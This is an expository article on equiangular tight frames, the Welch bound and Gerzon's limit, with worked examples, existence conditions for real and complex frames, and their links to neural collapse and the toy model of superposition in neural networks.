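# Equiangular tight frames, the Welch bound and the simplex geometry of neural collapse

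## What are nearly orthogonal vectors, and where do neural networks use them?

Frame theory is the part of linear algebra that studies sets of vectors which span a space but may outnumber its dimensions. Duffin and Schaeffer founded it in 1952 as a generalisation of Fourier series, and engineers later used it for denoising, wireless codes and analog-to-digital conversion. One problem in the field is how to place n vectors in d dimensions so that every pair is as close as possible to a right angle. The best solutions, where they exist, are called equiangular tight frames. Since 2020, researchers have found the simplest of them, the regular simplex, in neural networks, both in image classifiers late in training and in small networks that have to store more quantities than they have dimensions.

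### Overlap, dimension and rank

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For (1, 2) and (3, −1), it is 3 − 2 = 1. A unit vector has length 1. The inner product of two unit vectors, called their overlap, equals the cosine of the angle between them. The overlap is 1 for equal vectors, 0 for orthogonal (perpendicular) vectors and −1 for antipodal vectors, which point in opposite directions. Nearly orthogonal vectors have an overlap close to 0, though there is no fixed threshold. At an angle of 85°, for instance, the overlap is about 0.09.

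A space has d dimensions if it takes d numbers to specify a point in it. Any d + 1 vectors in such a space are linearly dependent, meaning that at least one of them is a sum of multiples of the others. *A Short Course on Frame Theory* (Morgenshtern and Bölcskei, 2011) gives the example of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) in the plane, where the third vector is the first minus the second. Mutually orthogonal unit vectors w₁, …, wₙ cannot be linearly dependent, because if w₁ = c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ, taking the inner product of both sides with w₁ would give 1 = 0. A d-dimensional space therefore has room for at most d mutually orthogonal unit vectors, and any larger set of unit vectors must include at least one pair that is not orthogonal.

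If the n vectors are the columns of a matrix W with d rows, the Gram matrix WᵀW is the n × n table of all their inner products, with 1s on the diagonal if the vectors have length 1. Two sets of vectors share a Gram matrix exactly when a rotation or reflection carries one set onto the other, as Fickus, Jasper and colleagues (2017) recall in *Equiangular tight frames that contain regular simplices*. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent columns, and the rank of WᵀW is at most d. For n orthogonal unit vectors, the Gram matrix would be the identity, which has rank n. This is impossible when n exceeds d, so the problem becomes how to approximate the identity with a matrix of lower rank.

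### Tight frames and equiangular tight frames

Multiplying in the other order gives WWᵀ, a d × d matrix called the frame operator. It maps a vector y to the sum of the wᵢ, each multiplied by its inner product with y. *Conic Frames, Cosine Measure, and Gaussian Frames* (Forstater and Strohmer, 2026) defines a frame as a collection of vectors for which the sum of the squares of these inner products lies between A‖y‖² and B‖y‖² for every y, where A and B are fixed positive constants. Finitely many vectors form a frame exactly when they span the space, or equivalently when W has rank d.

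In a tight frame, A = B. Then WWᵀ is A times the identity, so the vectors cover every direction equally, and we can reconstruct any vector y from its inner products with them: y = (1/A) Σ ⟨wᵢ, y⟩ wᵢ. If the wᵢ are unit vectors, A must be n/d, because WWᵀ has trace dA, WᵀW has trace n, and the two traces are always equal.

Tightness is a condition on the whole set, so individual pairs can still overlap heavily. *Coherence* is the largest absolute overlap between two different vectors. It ignores the sign of the overlap, so it depends only on the lines through the vectors, not on which way they point along those lines. *Metric, Schauder and Operator-Valued Frames* (2022) lists n equally spaced vectors on a circle as a tight frame for the plane whenever n is at least 3. Five such vectors point to the corners of a regular pentagon and have A = 5/2. Neighbours overlap by 0.31 and the remaining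 pairs by −0.81, so the coherence is 0.81.

An equiangular tight frame (ETF) is a tight frame of unit vectors in which every pair has the same absolute overlap. ETFs are exactly the sets that reach the Welch bound, a lower limit on the coherence of n unit vectors in d dimensions.

A *simplex ETF* is an ETF with n = d + 1. Its vectors run from the centre of a regular simplex to its corners, which are all equally far apart, as in an equilateral triangle in two dimensions or a regular tetrahedron in three. By symmetry, the n vectors sum to zero, so the inner product of w₁ with the sum is also zero. That inner product equals 1 plus n − 1 copies of the common overlap, so each overlap is −1/(n − 1). For the tetrahedron, this is −1/3, an angle of about 109.5°. In a larger space, the vectors of a simplex form an ETF for the (n − 1)-dimensional subspace they span.

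### Three vectors at 120°

The smallest interesting case is the triangle, which frame theorists call the Mercedes-Benz frame after the car maker's logo. Its vectors are w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The overlap of w₁ and w₂ is −1/2, and that of w₂ and w₃ is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. The Gram matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. Each of its rows sums to zero, so its columns are dependent and its rank is 2. The diagonal entries of the frame operator WWᵀ are 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2 and 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2, and the mixed products cancel. WWᵀ is therefore n/d = 3/2 times the identity, so the frame is tight. It is a simplex ETF with coherence 1/2.

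Reversing w₃ leaves the three lines, the coherence and the frame operator unchanged, but it changes two of the overlaps from −1/2 to +1/2. Fickus and colleagues define a regular simplex by absolute overlaps, so the reversed set still counts as one. The two sets can behave very differently in a neural network, because common network components treat positive and negative numbers differently. From here on, "simplex ETF" means the version with all overlaps negative.

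### The last layer of a classifier

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, which form a vector and so can be studied geometrically.

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of n classes. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) studies classifiers in which all the layers but the last turn the picture into a feature vector h of d numbers. For each class, the last layer has a weight vector wᵢ and a bias bᵢ that does not depend on the input. It computes the score ⟨wᵢ, h⟩ + bᵢ for every class and picks the class with the largest score. Training adjusts the weights and biases of all layers to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The loss here is cross-entropy, which stays above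 zero even when the network labels every training picture correctly, so training can continue past that point.

### Features as directions

Outside classifiers, "feature" usually means a single property of the input that a network represents, such as the colour red or the mention of a particular bridge. Researchers commonly assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If so, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the inner product of the activations with that direction measures roughly how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activations changes the network's behaviour accordingly.

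*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces the idea's popularity partly to a 2013 discovery about word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as if gender were a direction. Researchers later found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they amplified it, the model's text turned towards the bridge. But some language models place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture. The choice of feature also matters. In a network trained on the board game Othello, a linear readout of "black or white" was only 62–75% accurate, while one of "mine or yours" reached 99%. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which is as much as the evidence supports.

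If features are directions, the limit on the number of orthogonal directions matters in practice, because a network may have to represent many more features than it has dimensions. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by using non-orthogonal directions.

### The toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network to see whether this can happen at all. Its input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. S is the sparsity: the closer it is to 1, the fewer features are active at once, and an input with k active features is k-sparse. The network squeezes x down to the d numbers Wx, so column wᵢ of W is the direction of feature i. It then tries to restore the input by computing

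x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative entry with zero. The loss is the squared difference between x and x̂, weighted by each feature's importance and summed over the features.

If the Gram matrix in this formula were the identity, the network could return x unchanged with no bias. Its rank is at most d, so it cannot be the identity, and the overlaps between feature vectors add a false signal, called interference, from one feature to the readout of another. Elhage and colleagues note that without the ReLU, interference always outweighs the benefit of representing an extra feature, so the best the network can do is keep the d most important features and drop the rest.

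The three vectors at 120° show what the ReLU changes. Take three features, two dimensions and zero bias:

| Active features | Wx | WᵀWx | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w₁ | (1, −1/2, −1/2) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | −w₃ | (1/2, 1/2, −1) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network recovers one active feature exactly, because all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. It recovers two active features at half strength but still identifies the right pair. Three active features cancel out completely. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this loss with colours, giving red, green and blue one direction each in the plane. A dark red (red at 1/3, green and blue at 0) then lands on the same point as a salmon (red at 1, green and blue at 2/3). If at most two of the three primaries can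 be present, each point represents only one colour, so sparsity makes the compression workable.

Positive overlaps are harder to deal with. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) uses the example of a pentagon, with five features in two dimensions. When two neighbouring features are active at full strength, the inner product for each is 1.31 instead of 1. When only one is active, the inner product for each of its two neighbours is 0.31, which a ReLU alone doesn't remove. A bias of −0.31 would cancel this but also reduce the true signal to 0.69, which the network can offset with longer weight vectors.

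Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing from its activations. They would like to measure one feature at a time, but if features share dimensions, the measurement of one also picks up the others. This mixing also makes it harder to steer a network by adding a feature's direction to its activations because, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes, a direction estimated from limited data may contain traces of other features.

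It is not certain that large language models use superposition. The usual evidence is that individual neurons, the single coordinates of a layer, respond to several unrelated concepts. But Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can do this even when features do not outnumber them, and they still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. The toy model avoids this doubt because the experimenters chose its features.

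### One shape in two places

Papyan and colleagues found that, late in a classifier's training, the feature vectors of each class converge towards their mean, and the class means, measured from their common centre, approach a simplex ETF. They named this neural collapse. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues argue that three equally important and equally sparse features fit best into two dimensions as an equilateral triangle, and that the same reasoning leads to a simplex for n features in n − 1 dimensions. Both papers describe the same construction, which starts with the n standard basis vectors in n dimensions, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and removes from each its component along (1, 1, …, 1). The result is a simplex ETF, up to scale.

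But the two networks work under different constraints. The toy model has fewer dimensions than features, so some of its feature vectors must overlap. A classifier often has enough dimensions to avoid this. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) gives n ≤ d + 1 as the condition for n classes in d dimensions to collapse to a simplex. Whenever n ≤ d, the class weight vectors could be exactly orthogonal, with a coherence of 0. Instead, they settle at overlaps of −1/(n − 1), parallel to the centred class means. The need for low coherence may therefore explain the triangle in the toy model, but it cannot explain the simplex in a classifier with n ≤ d. Ivanitskiy and colleagues, who approach the subject from frame theory, see "certain qualitative similarities" between the two phenomena but regard them as distinct.

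## How small can the overlaps be?

When there are more vectors than dimensions, some overlap has to remain, and the Welch bound limits how small the largest one can be. If n unit vectors in d dimensions have coherence μ, and n is at least d, then

μ ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

Lloyd Welch published the bound in 1974 with communication systems in mind. When several senders share a channel, each can have its own signal, a vector of d numbers, and the receiver singles out one sender by taking the inner product of what it receives with that sender's signal. Overlaps between signals then cause crosstalk, which corresponds to interference in the toy model. According to *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009), the bound became a standard tool for designing communication and radar signals.

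### The proof

The proof uses only the trace and rank of the Gram matrix G = WᵀW. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix add up to its trace, their squares add up to the sum of its squared entries, and the number of non-zero eigenvalues is its rank.

The diagonal of G consists of n ones, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most d of them are non-zero. Among all lists of d numbers with sum n, the list with the smallest sum of squares has every number equal to n/d, which gives d(n/d)² = n²/d. Therefore

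Σᵢⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² ≥ n²/d.

The diagonal contributes n to this sum. Subtracting it leaves at least n²/d − n = n(n − d)/d for the squared overlaps between different vectors. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different vectors, so the average squared overlap is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). The largest squared overlap is at least the average, and taking the square root gives the Welch bound.

For the three vectors at 120°, the eigenvalues are 3/2, 3/2 and 0. Their squares add up to 4.5, which is exactly 3²/2. Subtracting 3 leaves 1.5 for six ordered pairs, or 1/4 each, so each overlap is √(1/4) = 1/2.

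### When vectors reach the bound

The proof uses two inequalities, and each has its own condition for equality. The average squared overlap is as small as possible exactly when the frame is tight. Fickus and Mixon (2016), in *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames*, derive this from an identity that amounts to

Σᵢⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² − n²/d = ‖WWᵀ − (n/d)I‖²,

where the right-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix between the bars. It is never negative, which proves the inequality again, and it is zero only if WWᵀ is n/d times the identity. The largest squared overlap, for its part, equals the average exactly when all pairs have the same absolute overlap. Only an ETF meets both conditions.

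The regular pentagon is tight but not equiangular. Its average squared overlap is the minimum, 3/8, so the Welch bound is √(3/8) ≈ 0.61, but its coherence is 0.81. No five vectors in the plane have lower coherence, because five lines through a point split a half-turn into five angles, the smallest of which is at most 36°, and the cosine of 36° is 0.81. The Welch bound is therefore unattainable for five vectors in the plane, as it is for many other pairs of d and n.

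Vectors can also be equiangular without being tight. The 12 corners of a regular icosahedron form six opposite pairs, and taking one unit vector from each pair gives an ETF of six vectors in three dimensions, with absolute overlaps of 1/√5, or 0.447. If we remove one vector, the other five are still equiangular, but they no longer cover all directions equally. Their coherence is still 0.447, which is above the Welch bound of 0.408 for five vectors in three dimensions.

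### The size of the bound

| d | n | Minimum average squared overlap | Welch bound | Corresponding angle | 1/√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 60° | 0.707 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.447 | 63.4° | 0.577 |
| 25 | 50 | 0.0204 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | 81.8° | 0.2 |
| 4,096 | 65,536 | 0.000229 | 0.015 | 89.1° | 0.016 |

The angles are between lines, so the 60° in the top row belongs to the three vectors at 120°.

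The bound equals 1/√d times √((n − d)/(n − 1)). As n grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the bound rises towards 1/√d. It is about 71% of 1/√d at n = 2d and 97% at n = 16d. When n is much larger than d, adding vectors barely changes the bound, and halving it takes about four times as many dimensions.

If d stays fixed and n grows without limit, the vectors crowd together and the smallest achievable coherence approaches 1. The Welch bound levels off below 1, so it is far too low for very large n.

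### Average overlap and worst overlap

In the toy model without a ReLU, the interference term in the loss is the sum of the squared overlaps. Elhage and colleagues contrast this with coherence in an aside, describing the two as the L² and L^∞ norms of the vector of all pairwise overlaps. The L² norm is the square root of the sum of squares, so the interference term is the L² norm squared. The L^∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. The Welch bound sets a lower limit on both. In *Frame Moments and Welch Bound with Erasures*, Haikin and Zamir (2018) state it as a bound on the root mean square overlap, without mentioning the maximum.

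Two sets of vectors can have the same sum of squared overlaps but very different coherence. For example, 25 mutually orthogonal unit vectors in 25 dimensions, together with their opposites, form a set of 50 vectors in 25 antipodal pairs. Of the 2,450 ordered pairs in this set, 50 have a squared overlap of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is 1/49. In an ETF of the same size, every pair has a squared overlap of 1/49. The coherence is 1 for the antipodal set and 1/7 for the ETF. A loss that depends only on the sum of squared overlaps has the same value for both.

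Random vectors come close to the minimum average squared overlap when n is large relative to d. The expected squared overlap of two independent random directions is 1/d, which for 65,536 vectors in 4,096 dimensions is only about 7% above the minimum. An average near the Welch bound is therefore weak evidence that a trained network's vectors are efficiently arranged.

### Separate matrices for encoding and decoding

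The toy model reads out its features with the transpose of W, but a network can also have a separate readout. Let V be a matrix with n rows, where row vᵢ reads out feature i, and let M = VW. The entry Mᵢⱼ is the response of readout i to feature j, and the diagonal entry Mᵢᵢ, its response to its own feature, is called the gain.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that the same limit applies if every gain is 1. The squared off-diagonal entries of M then add up to at least n(n − d)/d, so at least one of these entries reaches the Welch bound in absolute value. M still has trace n and rank at most d, but it need not be symmetric, so the eigenvalue argument no longer works. Borobia and colleagues instead use an argument from singular values, which they describe as standard. The lower bound on the sum can also be proved with a projection. Let P be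 the orthogonal projection onto the column space of M. Then PM = M, and the squared entries of P add up to its rank, which is at most d. The trace of PM is a sum of products of entries of P and M, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives n² ≤ d Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ².

The lower limit applies to the ratio of interference to gain. Without the condition on the gain, the limit would appear to fail, because shrinking V shrinks every entry of M. Borobia and colleagues give an example in which the features are three vectors at 120° and the readouts are the same vectors multiplied by 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20. The largest off-diagonal entry is then 1/20, a tenth of the Welch bound of 1/2. But the gains, which are the readouts' responses to their own features, shrink by the same factors. Dividing each row by its gain brings the largest off-diagonal entry back to exactly 1/2.

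A separate decoder therefore cannot reduce interference below the bound, but it allows more encoders to reach it. Equality in the average requires M to be n/d times a projection, which makes M the Gram matrix of a tight frame even if W is not tight. Suppose we stretch the three vectors at 120° by a factor of 3 along the horizontal axis and shrink the readout vectors by the same factor along that axis. The inner products in M stay the same, so the interference is still 1/2, but the encoding vectors now have a coherence of 0.87 after normalisation. When a network has its own decoder, the angles between its encoding vectors therefore do not determine how much interference a good readout would have.

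### What Rankin proved

*Game of Sloanes* (2019) lists other names for the Welch bound, including the Welch–Rankin bound, the first Rankin bound and the simplex bound. These names go back to Rankin's 1955 paper *The Closest Packing of Spherical Caps in n Dimensions*, which is about how many equal caps fit on a sphere without overlapping. In that problem, a vector and its opposite are points on a real sphere and are as far apart as possible, but for coherence they count as the same line.

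The packing result behind these names is that among n unit vectors, some pair has an overlap of at least −1/(n − 1). The sum of the vectors has a squared length of n plus all the overlaps, and this cannot be negative. To apply the result to lines, we replace each vector w by the matrix wwᵀ − I/d, which is the same for w and −w. If we treat these matrices as vectors of d² entries, the inner product of two of them is ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² − 1/d, and each has squared length 1 − 1/d. So for some pair,

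(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² − 1/d)/(1 − 1/d) ≥ −1/(n − 1),

and solving for the overlap gives the Welch bound. Equality holds exactly when the matrices form a regular simplex. Every ETF, however many vectors it has, is in this sense a simplex in a larger space.

The same substitution gives another limit. In a space of D dimensions, at most D + 1 vectors can all form obtuse angles with each other. The matrices here are symmetric and have trace zero, so for real vectors D is d(d + 1)/2 − 1. With more than d(d + 1)/2 vectors, some pair of matrices must have a non-negative inner product, so the coherence is at least 1/√d. This is the orthoplex bound. For the five vectors of the pentagon it gives 0.71, compared with 0.61 from the Welch bound.

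Rankin's earlier work implies the bound on coherence, but only after this change of space. Welch stated the bound directly for signals, allowed complex vectors, and proved a family of further bounds.

### Higher-order bounds

Welch's family has one bound for each whole number t, the order, and the bound above is the case t = 1. Datta and colleagues derive the others by repeating the same proof in a larger space. For t = 2 in the plane, for example, we can replace (x, y) by (x², √2·xy, y²). The inner product of two such vectors is the square of the original inner product. In general, the new vectors contain all products of t coordinates and lie in a space of D dimensions, where D is the binomial coefficient "d + t − 1 choose t". Putting D in place of d gives

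μ²ᵗ ≥ (n − D)/(D(n − 1)).

This is informative only if n exceeds D, which grows quickly with t.

Real vectors obey a stricter version of Welch's bounds. Tan (2016), in *Energy optimization for distributions on the sphere and improvement to the Welch bounds*, shows that the average of ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²ᵗ over all pairs, including each vector with itself, cannot be lower than it is for directions drawn uniformly from the sphere. At t = 2 the minimum is 3/(d(d + 2)), compared with Welch's 2/(d(d + 1)). Tan later found that earlier authors had credited the result to Venkov. The result explains a numerical experiment by Datta and colleagues, who searched for the seven vectors in the plane whose inner products have the smallest sum of sixth powers. The best sum they found was 15.3128, which is well above Welch's third-order bound of 12.25 but almost equal to the bound of 15.3125 for real vectors.

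For coherence, the second-order bound is stronger than the first-order one when n exceeds d(d + 1)/2 for real vectors or d² for complex ones. No ETF can have more vectors than that, because it would reach the first-order bound and so violate the second-order one. For the pentagon, the real bounds of orders 1 to 5 are 0.61, 0.68, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.75, after which the values fall. The true minimum is 0.81. In 4,096 dimensions, the second-order bound is stronger only beyond about 8.4 million real vectors, so the first-order bound is stronger for 65,536 features.

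Higher powers give more weight to large overlaps, so higher-order bounds also provide information about the range between the average and the worst overlap. Deregowska and Lewandowska (2026), in *From Sidelnikov-Welch bounds to projection constants*, link each order to the one before. For real vectors, the sum of the fourth powers of the overlaps is at least 3/(d + 2) times the sum of their squares, where both sums include the diagonal. Repeating such steps recovers the known bounds, but a single step gives a stronger bound for a set that is not tight. For the five icosahedron vectors, the squared overlaps add up to 9, above the minimum of 25/3, so the fourth powers must add up to at least 5.4. The direct bound gives only 5, and the actual sum is 5.8.

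*Stronger Welch Bounds and Optimal Approximate k-Designs* (Castellano, Grinko and colleagues, 2026) improves the higher-order bounds for sets of complex vectors that are too small to reach them. A set needs at least d² vectors to reach the average bound at order 2, and at least d²(d + 1)/2 at order 3. The proof compares two matrices, the average of t-fold products over the n vectors and the same average over all directions. Rearranging their entries preserves the sum of squares but gives the matrix for all directions a higher rank than n vectors can produce. The eigenvalues of that rearranged matrix determine the minimum mismatch between the two.

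Castellano and colleagues give an example with d + 1 orthonormal bases in d dimensions, where any two vectors from different bases have a squared overlap of 1/d. In three dimensions, there are 12 vectors, and the sixth powers of their overlaps average 1/9 over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself. Welch's third-order lower bound is 1/10, but Castellano and colleagues prove that 1/9 is the minimum for any tight frame of 12 vectors in that space.

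The improvement leaves the first-order bound unchanged for n ≥ d. At second order, it applies only to fewer than d² vectors, and the lower bound it then implies on the coherence is always weaker than the ordinary Welch bound.

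## For which numbers of vectors and dimensions do equiangular tight frames exist?

Only an ETF reaches the Welch bound, and for most pairs of d and n no real ETF exists. One reason is that the dimension d limits how many lines can be equiangular, whether or not they form a tight frame.

### Gerzon's limit

The second-order Welch bound limits an ETF in d dimensions to d(d + 1)/2 real or d² complex vectors. The same limits, known as Gerzon's bound, apply to any set of lines through the origin that all meet at the same angle.

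To prove it, choose a unit vector wᵢ along each line, and let μ < 1 be the common absolute overlap. The matrix wᵢwᵢᵀ is the projection onto line i. Treated as vectors, as in the derivation from Rankin's result, these projections have squared length 1, and any two of them have inner product μ². Now suppose that some combination Σ cᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ is zero. Taking the inner product with wⱼwⱼᵀ gives

(1 − μ²)cⱼ + μ²(c₁ + … + cₙ) = 0.

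The second term is the same for every j, so all the coefficients equal a single number c, and the equation becomes c(1 + (n − 1)μ²) = 0. Hence c = 0, and the projections are linearly independent. They are symmetric d × d matrices, which form a space of dimension d(d + 1)/2, one for each entry on or above the diagonal, so there can be at most d(d + 1)/2 projections. For complex vectors, the projections are Hermitian matrices (equal to their own conjugate transpose). A Hermitian matrix has d real numbers on the diagonal and d(d − 1)/2 complex numbers above it, so the space of these matrices has d² real dimensions.

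The vertices of an equilateral triangle reach the limit of 3 for real vectors in the plane, and the six lines through opposite vertices of a regular icosahedron reach the limit of 6 in three dimensions.

### Two ETFs built by hand

Let φ = (1 + √5)/2 be the golden ratio, which satisfies φ² = φ + 1. The axes of the icosahedron run along

(0, 1, φ), (0, 1, −φ), (1, φ, 0), (1, −φ, 0), (φ, 0, 1), (−φ, 0, 1).

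Every vector has squared length 1 + φ² = φ + 2, and the inner product of any two is either φ or 1 − φ² = −φ. After we scale the vectors to unit length, every pair has absolute inner product φ/(φ + 2) = 1/√5. The matrix with these vectors as columns has three orthogonal rows of equal length, so the frame is tight.

With complex numbers, seven vectors fit in three dimensions. The inner product now uses the complex conjugate of one of the two vectors, and the absolute overlap is the modulus of the result. Let ω = e^(2πi/7). The 7-point Fourier matrix has the entry ωˢᵗ in row s and column t, both numbered from 0 to 6. We keep only rows 1, 2 and 4 and divide by √3, so that column t becomes

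wₜ = (ωᵗ, ω²ᵗ, ω⁴ᵗ)/√3.

The overlap of two columns whose numbers differ by u is (ωᵘ + ω²ᵘ + ω⁴ᵘ)/3. Multiplying this by its conjugate gives a sum of nine powers of ω, divided by 9. Three of these terms are 1, and the exponents of the other six are u times the differences 1 − 2, 1 − 4, 2 − 1, 2 − 4, 4 − 1 and 4 − 2, which modulo 7 are 6, 4, 1, 5, 3 and 2. Every non-zero remainder occurs once, so these six terms are all the seventh roots of unity except 1, and they add up to −1. Each squared overlap is therefore (3 − 1)/9 = 2/9, the square of the Welch bound.

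A set like {1, 2, 4}, in which every non-zero difference occurs equally often, is called a difference set. Fickus and Mixon explain how any difference set of d elements in a finite abelian group of n elements gives an ETF in the same way, and they list ten families of such sets. But the existence of ETFs does not follow a smooth pattern. In three complex dimensions there are ETFs of six, seven and nine vectors but none of eight, and Szöllősi needed a heavy computer-algebra calculation to rule out eight.

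### The Naimark complement

Each ETF of n vectors in d < n dimensions is paired with an ETF of n vectors in n − d dimensions, called its *Naimark complement*. If G is the Gram matrix of the first ETF, its eigenvalues are n/d, which occurs d times, and 0, which occurs n − d times. So P = (d/n)G is a projection of rank d, and I − P is a projection of rank n − d. The diagonal entries of I − P are all (n − d)/n, so multiplying it by n/(n − d) gives the Gram matrix of n unit vectors in n − d dimensions. Each new overlap is −d/(n − d) times the original, so the absolute overlaps are still all equal.

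The simplex ETF is the complement of a trivial frame, the number 1 repeated n times in one dimension. All overlaps in the trivial frame are 1, and it is tight because one dimension has only one direction to cover. Its complement has n vectors in n − 1 dimensions, with overlaps −1/(n − 1).

The seven complex vectors in three dimensions likewise have a complement of seven vectors in four dimensions, with coherence (3/4)(√2/3) ≈ 0.354. An ETF's complement must also satisfy Gerzon's limit, which rules out further cases. For example, five real vectors in three dimensions are within the limit of 6, but they cannot form an ETF because their complement would be five equiangular lines in the plane, where the limit is 3.

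### Why real ETFs are rare

For real vectors, the overlaps of an ETF are all +μ or −μ. The matrix S = (G − I)/μ therefore has zeros on the diagonal and ±1 everywhere else. From the eigenvalues of G and the formula for the Welch bound, the eigenvalues of S have absolute values

√((n − d)(n − 1)/d) and √(d(n − 1)/(n − d)),

the first occurring d times and the second n − d times. Since S consists of whole numbers, any rational eigenvalue must be a whole number, and irrational ones would have to come in conjugate pairs that occur equally often. That is possible only if d = n − d. When n ≠ 2d, both square roots are therefore whole numbers.

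They also have to be odd. If an eigenvalue λ were even, S − λI would agree modulo 2 with the matrix that has 0 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. That matrix has rank at least n − 1, so λ could occur only once, which happens only in one dimension or for a simplex. The triangle is a simplex, so it can have a coherence of 1/2. Since the second square root is 1/μ, every real ETF with n ≠ 2d has a coherence of one over an odd whole number, apart from orthonormal bases, one-dimensional frames and simplices.

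Ten vectors in four dimensions, for example, would meet Gerzon's limit exactly, but the condition rules them out because √(4 × 9/6) = √6 is not a whole number. For 16 vectors in six dimensions the two roots are 5 and 3, so the condition allows an ETF, and one exists. For n = 2d, Fickus and Mixon quote a separate condition, that d must be odd and 2d − 1 must be a sum of two squares. This excludes 22 vectors in 11 dimensions, because 21 is not a sum of two squares.

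A real ETF exists for only five of the 50 pairs with d from 3 to 7 and n from d + 2 to d(d + 1)/2. These pairs make up the first five rows of this table.

| d | n | Gerzon's limit | Coherence | Vertices of the graph | Neighbours of each vertex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 1/√5 ≈ 0.447 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 1/3 | 9 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 21 | 1/3 | 15 | 6 |
| 7 | 14 | 28 | 1/√13 ≈ 0.277 | 13 | 6 |
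| 7 | 28 | 28 | 1/3 | 27 | 10 |
| 23 | 276 | 276 | 1/5 | 275 | 112 |

Neural networks normally compute with real numbers, so these restrictions apply to them and can be severe at realistic sizes. If the coherence is 1/s, then n = d + d(d − 1)/(s² − d). In 4,096 dimensions s is odd, so s² − 4,096 is odd and has to divide 4,095. The only candidates for s are the 13 odd numbers from 65 to 89, and none of them meets this condition. The case n = 2d fails because 4,096 is even. A real ETF in 4,096 dimensions is therefore either an orthonormal basis or a simplex.

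### Graphs behind the real cases

The last two columns of the table refer to a translation into graph theory. We reverse some of the vectors so that all of them have a positive overlap with the last one, then remove the last one. We draw a vertex for each remaining vector and join two vertices if their vectors have a negative overlap. The resulting graph is strongly regular, which means that all vertices have the same number of neighbours, every pair of joined vertices has the same number of common neighbours, and so does every pair of unjoined vertices, though the two numbers may differ. Conversely, every strongly regular graph with suitable parameters gives a real ETF.

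When the icosahedron stands on one corner, its vertical axis can be the last vector. The upper ends of the other five axes form a pentagon around the top. Corners next to each other on the pentagon have a positive overlap, and corners two steps apart have a negative one. The graph joins the pairs with negative overlap, so it is a five-pointed star. Each vertex has two neighbours, and two vertices have no neighbour in common if they are joined and exactly one if they are not.

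For 16 vectors in six dimensions, the graph's 15 vertices are the 15 possible pairs from six people, and two vertices are joined if their pairs have nobody in common. The ETF can also be built from simplices, by a method that Fickus and Mixon describe for more general block designs. Each of the six coordinates corresponds to one edge of a tetrahedron, and three edges meet at each corner. There are four vectors for each corner. In the coordinates of that corner's three edges, they are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), divided by √3, and their other three coordinates are zero. Vectors from the same corner overlap by −1/3. Two different corners share one edge, so their vectors overlap by ±1/3.

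The 28 vectors in seven dimensions are the rearrangements of (3, 3, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1), divided by √24. Each vector's eight coordinates add up to zero, so the vectors lie in a seven-dimensional subspace.

A real ETF that reaches Gerzon's limit has coherence 1/√(d + 2), so when d > 3, d + 2 must be an odd square. The first candidates for d are 7, 23, 47, 79 and 119. Such ETFs exist for d = 7 and d = 23. Makhnev ruled out 47 by showing that the corresponding graph does not exist, and Bannai, Munemasa and Venkov ruled out 79 and certain larger dimensions. As of Fickus and Mixon's 2016 survey, no other such ETFs had been found.

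### Zauner's conjecture

Complex ETFs are far less restricted than real ones. In 1999 Gerhard Zauner conjectured that d² equiangular lines exist in every complex dimension d. Physicists call such a set a SIC (symmetric informationally complete measurement), because the probabilities of its d² outcomes determine an unknown quantum state. The squared overlap between any two different lines in a SIC is 1/(d + 1).

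In three dimensions, we can get nine such vectors from (0, 1, −1)/√2 by shifting its entries cyclically and multiplying them by successive powers of one of the three cube roots of unity. Any two of these vectors have an inner product of modulus 1/2, whether it comes from one shared non-zero position or is the sum of the products at two. Zauner conjectured that a starting vector of this kind, called a fiducial vector, exists in every dimension. By 2016, according to Fickus and Mixon, exact solutions were known in every dimension up to 17 and a few larger ones, and numerical solutions up to 67.

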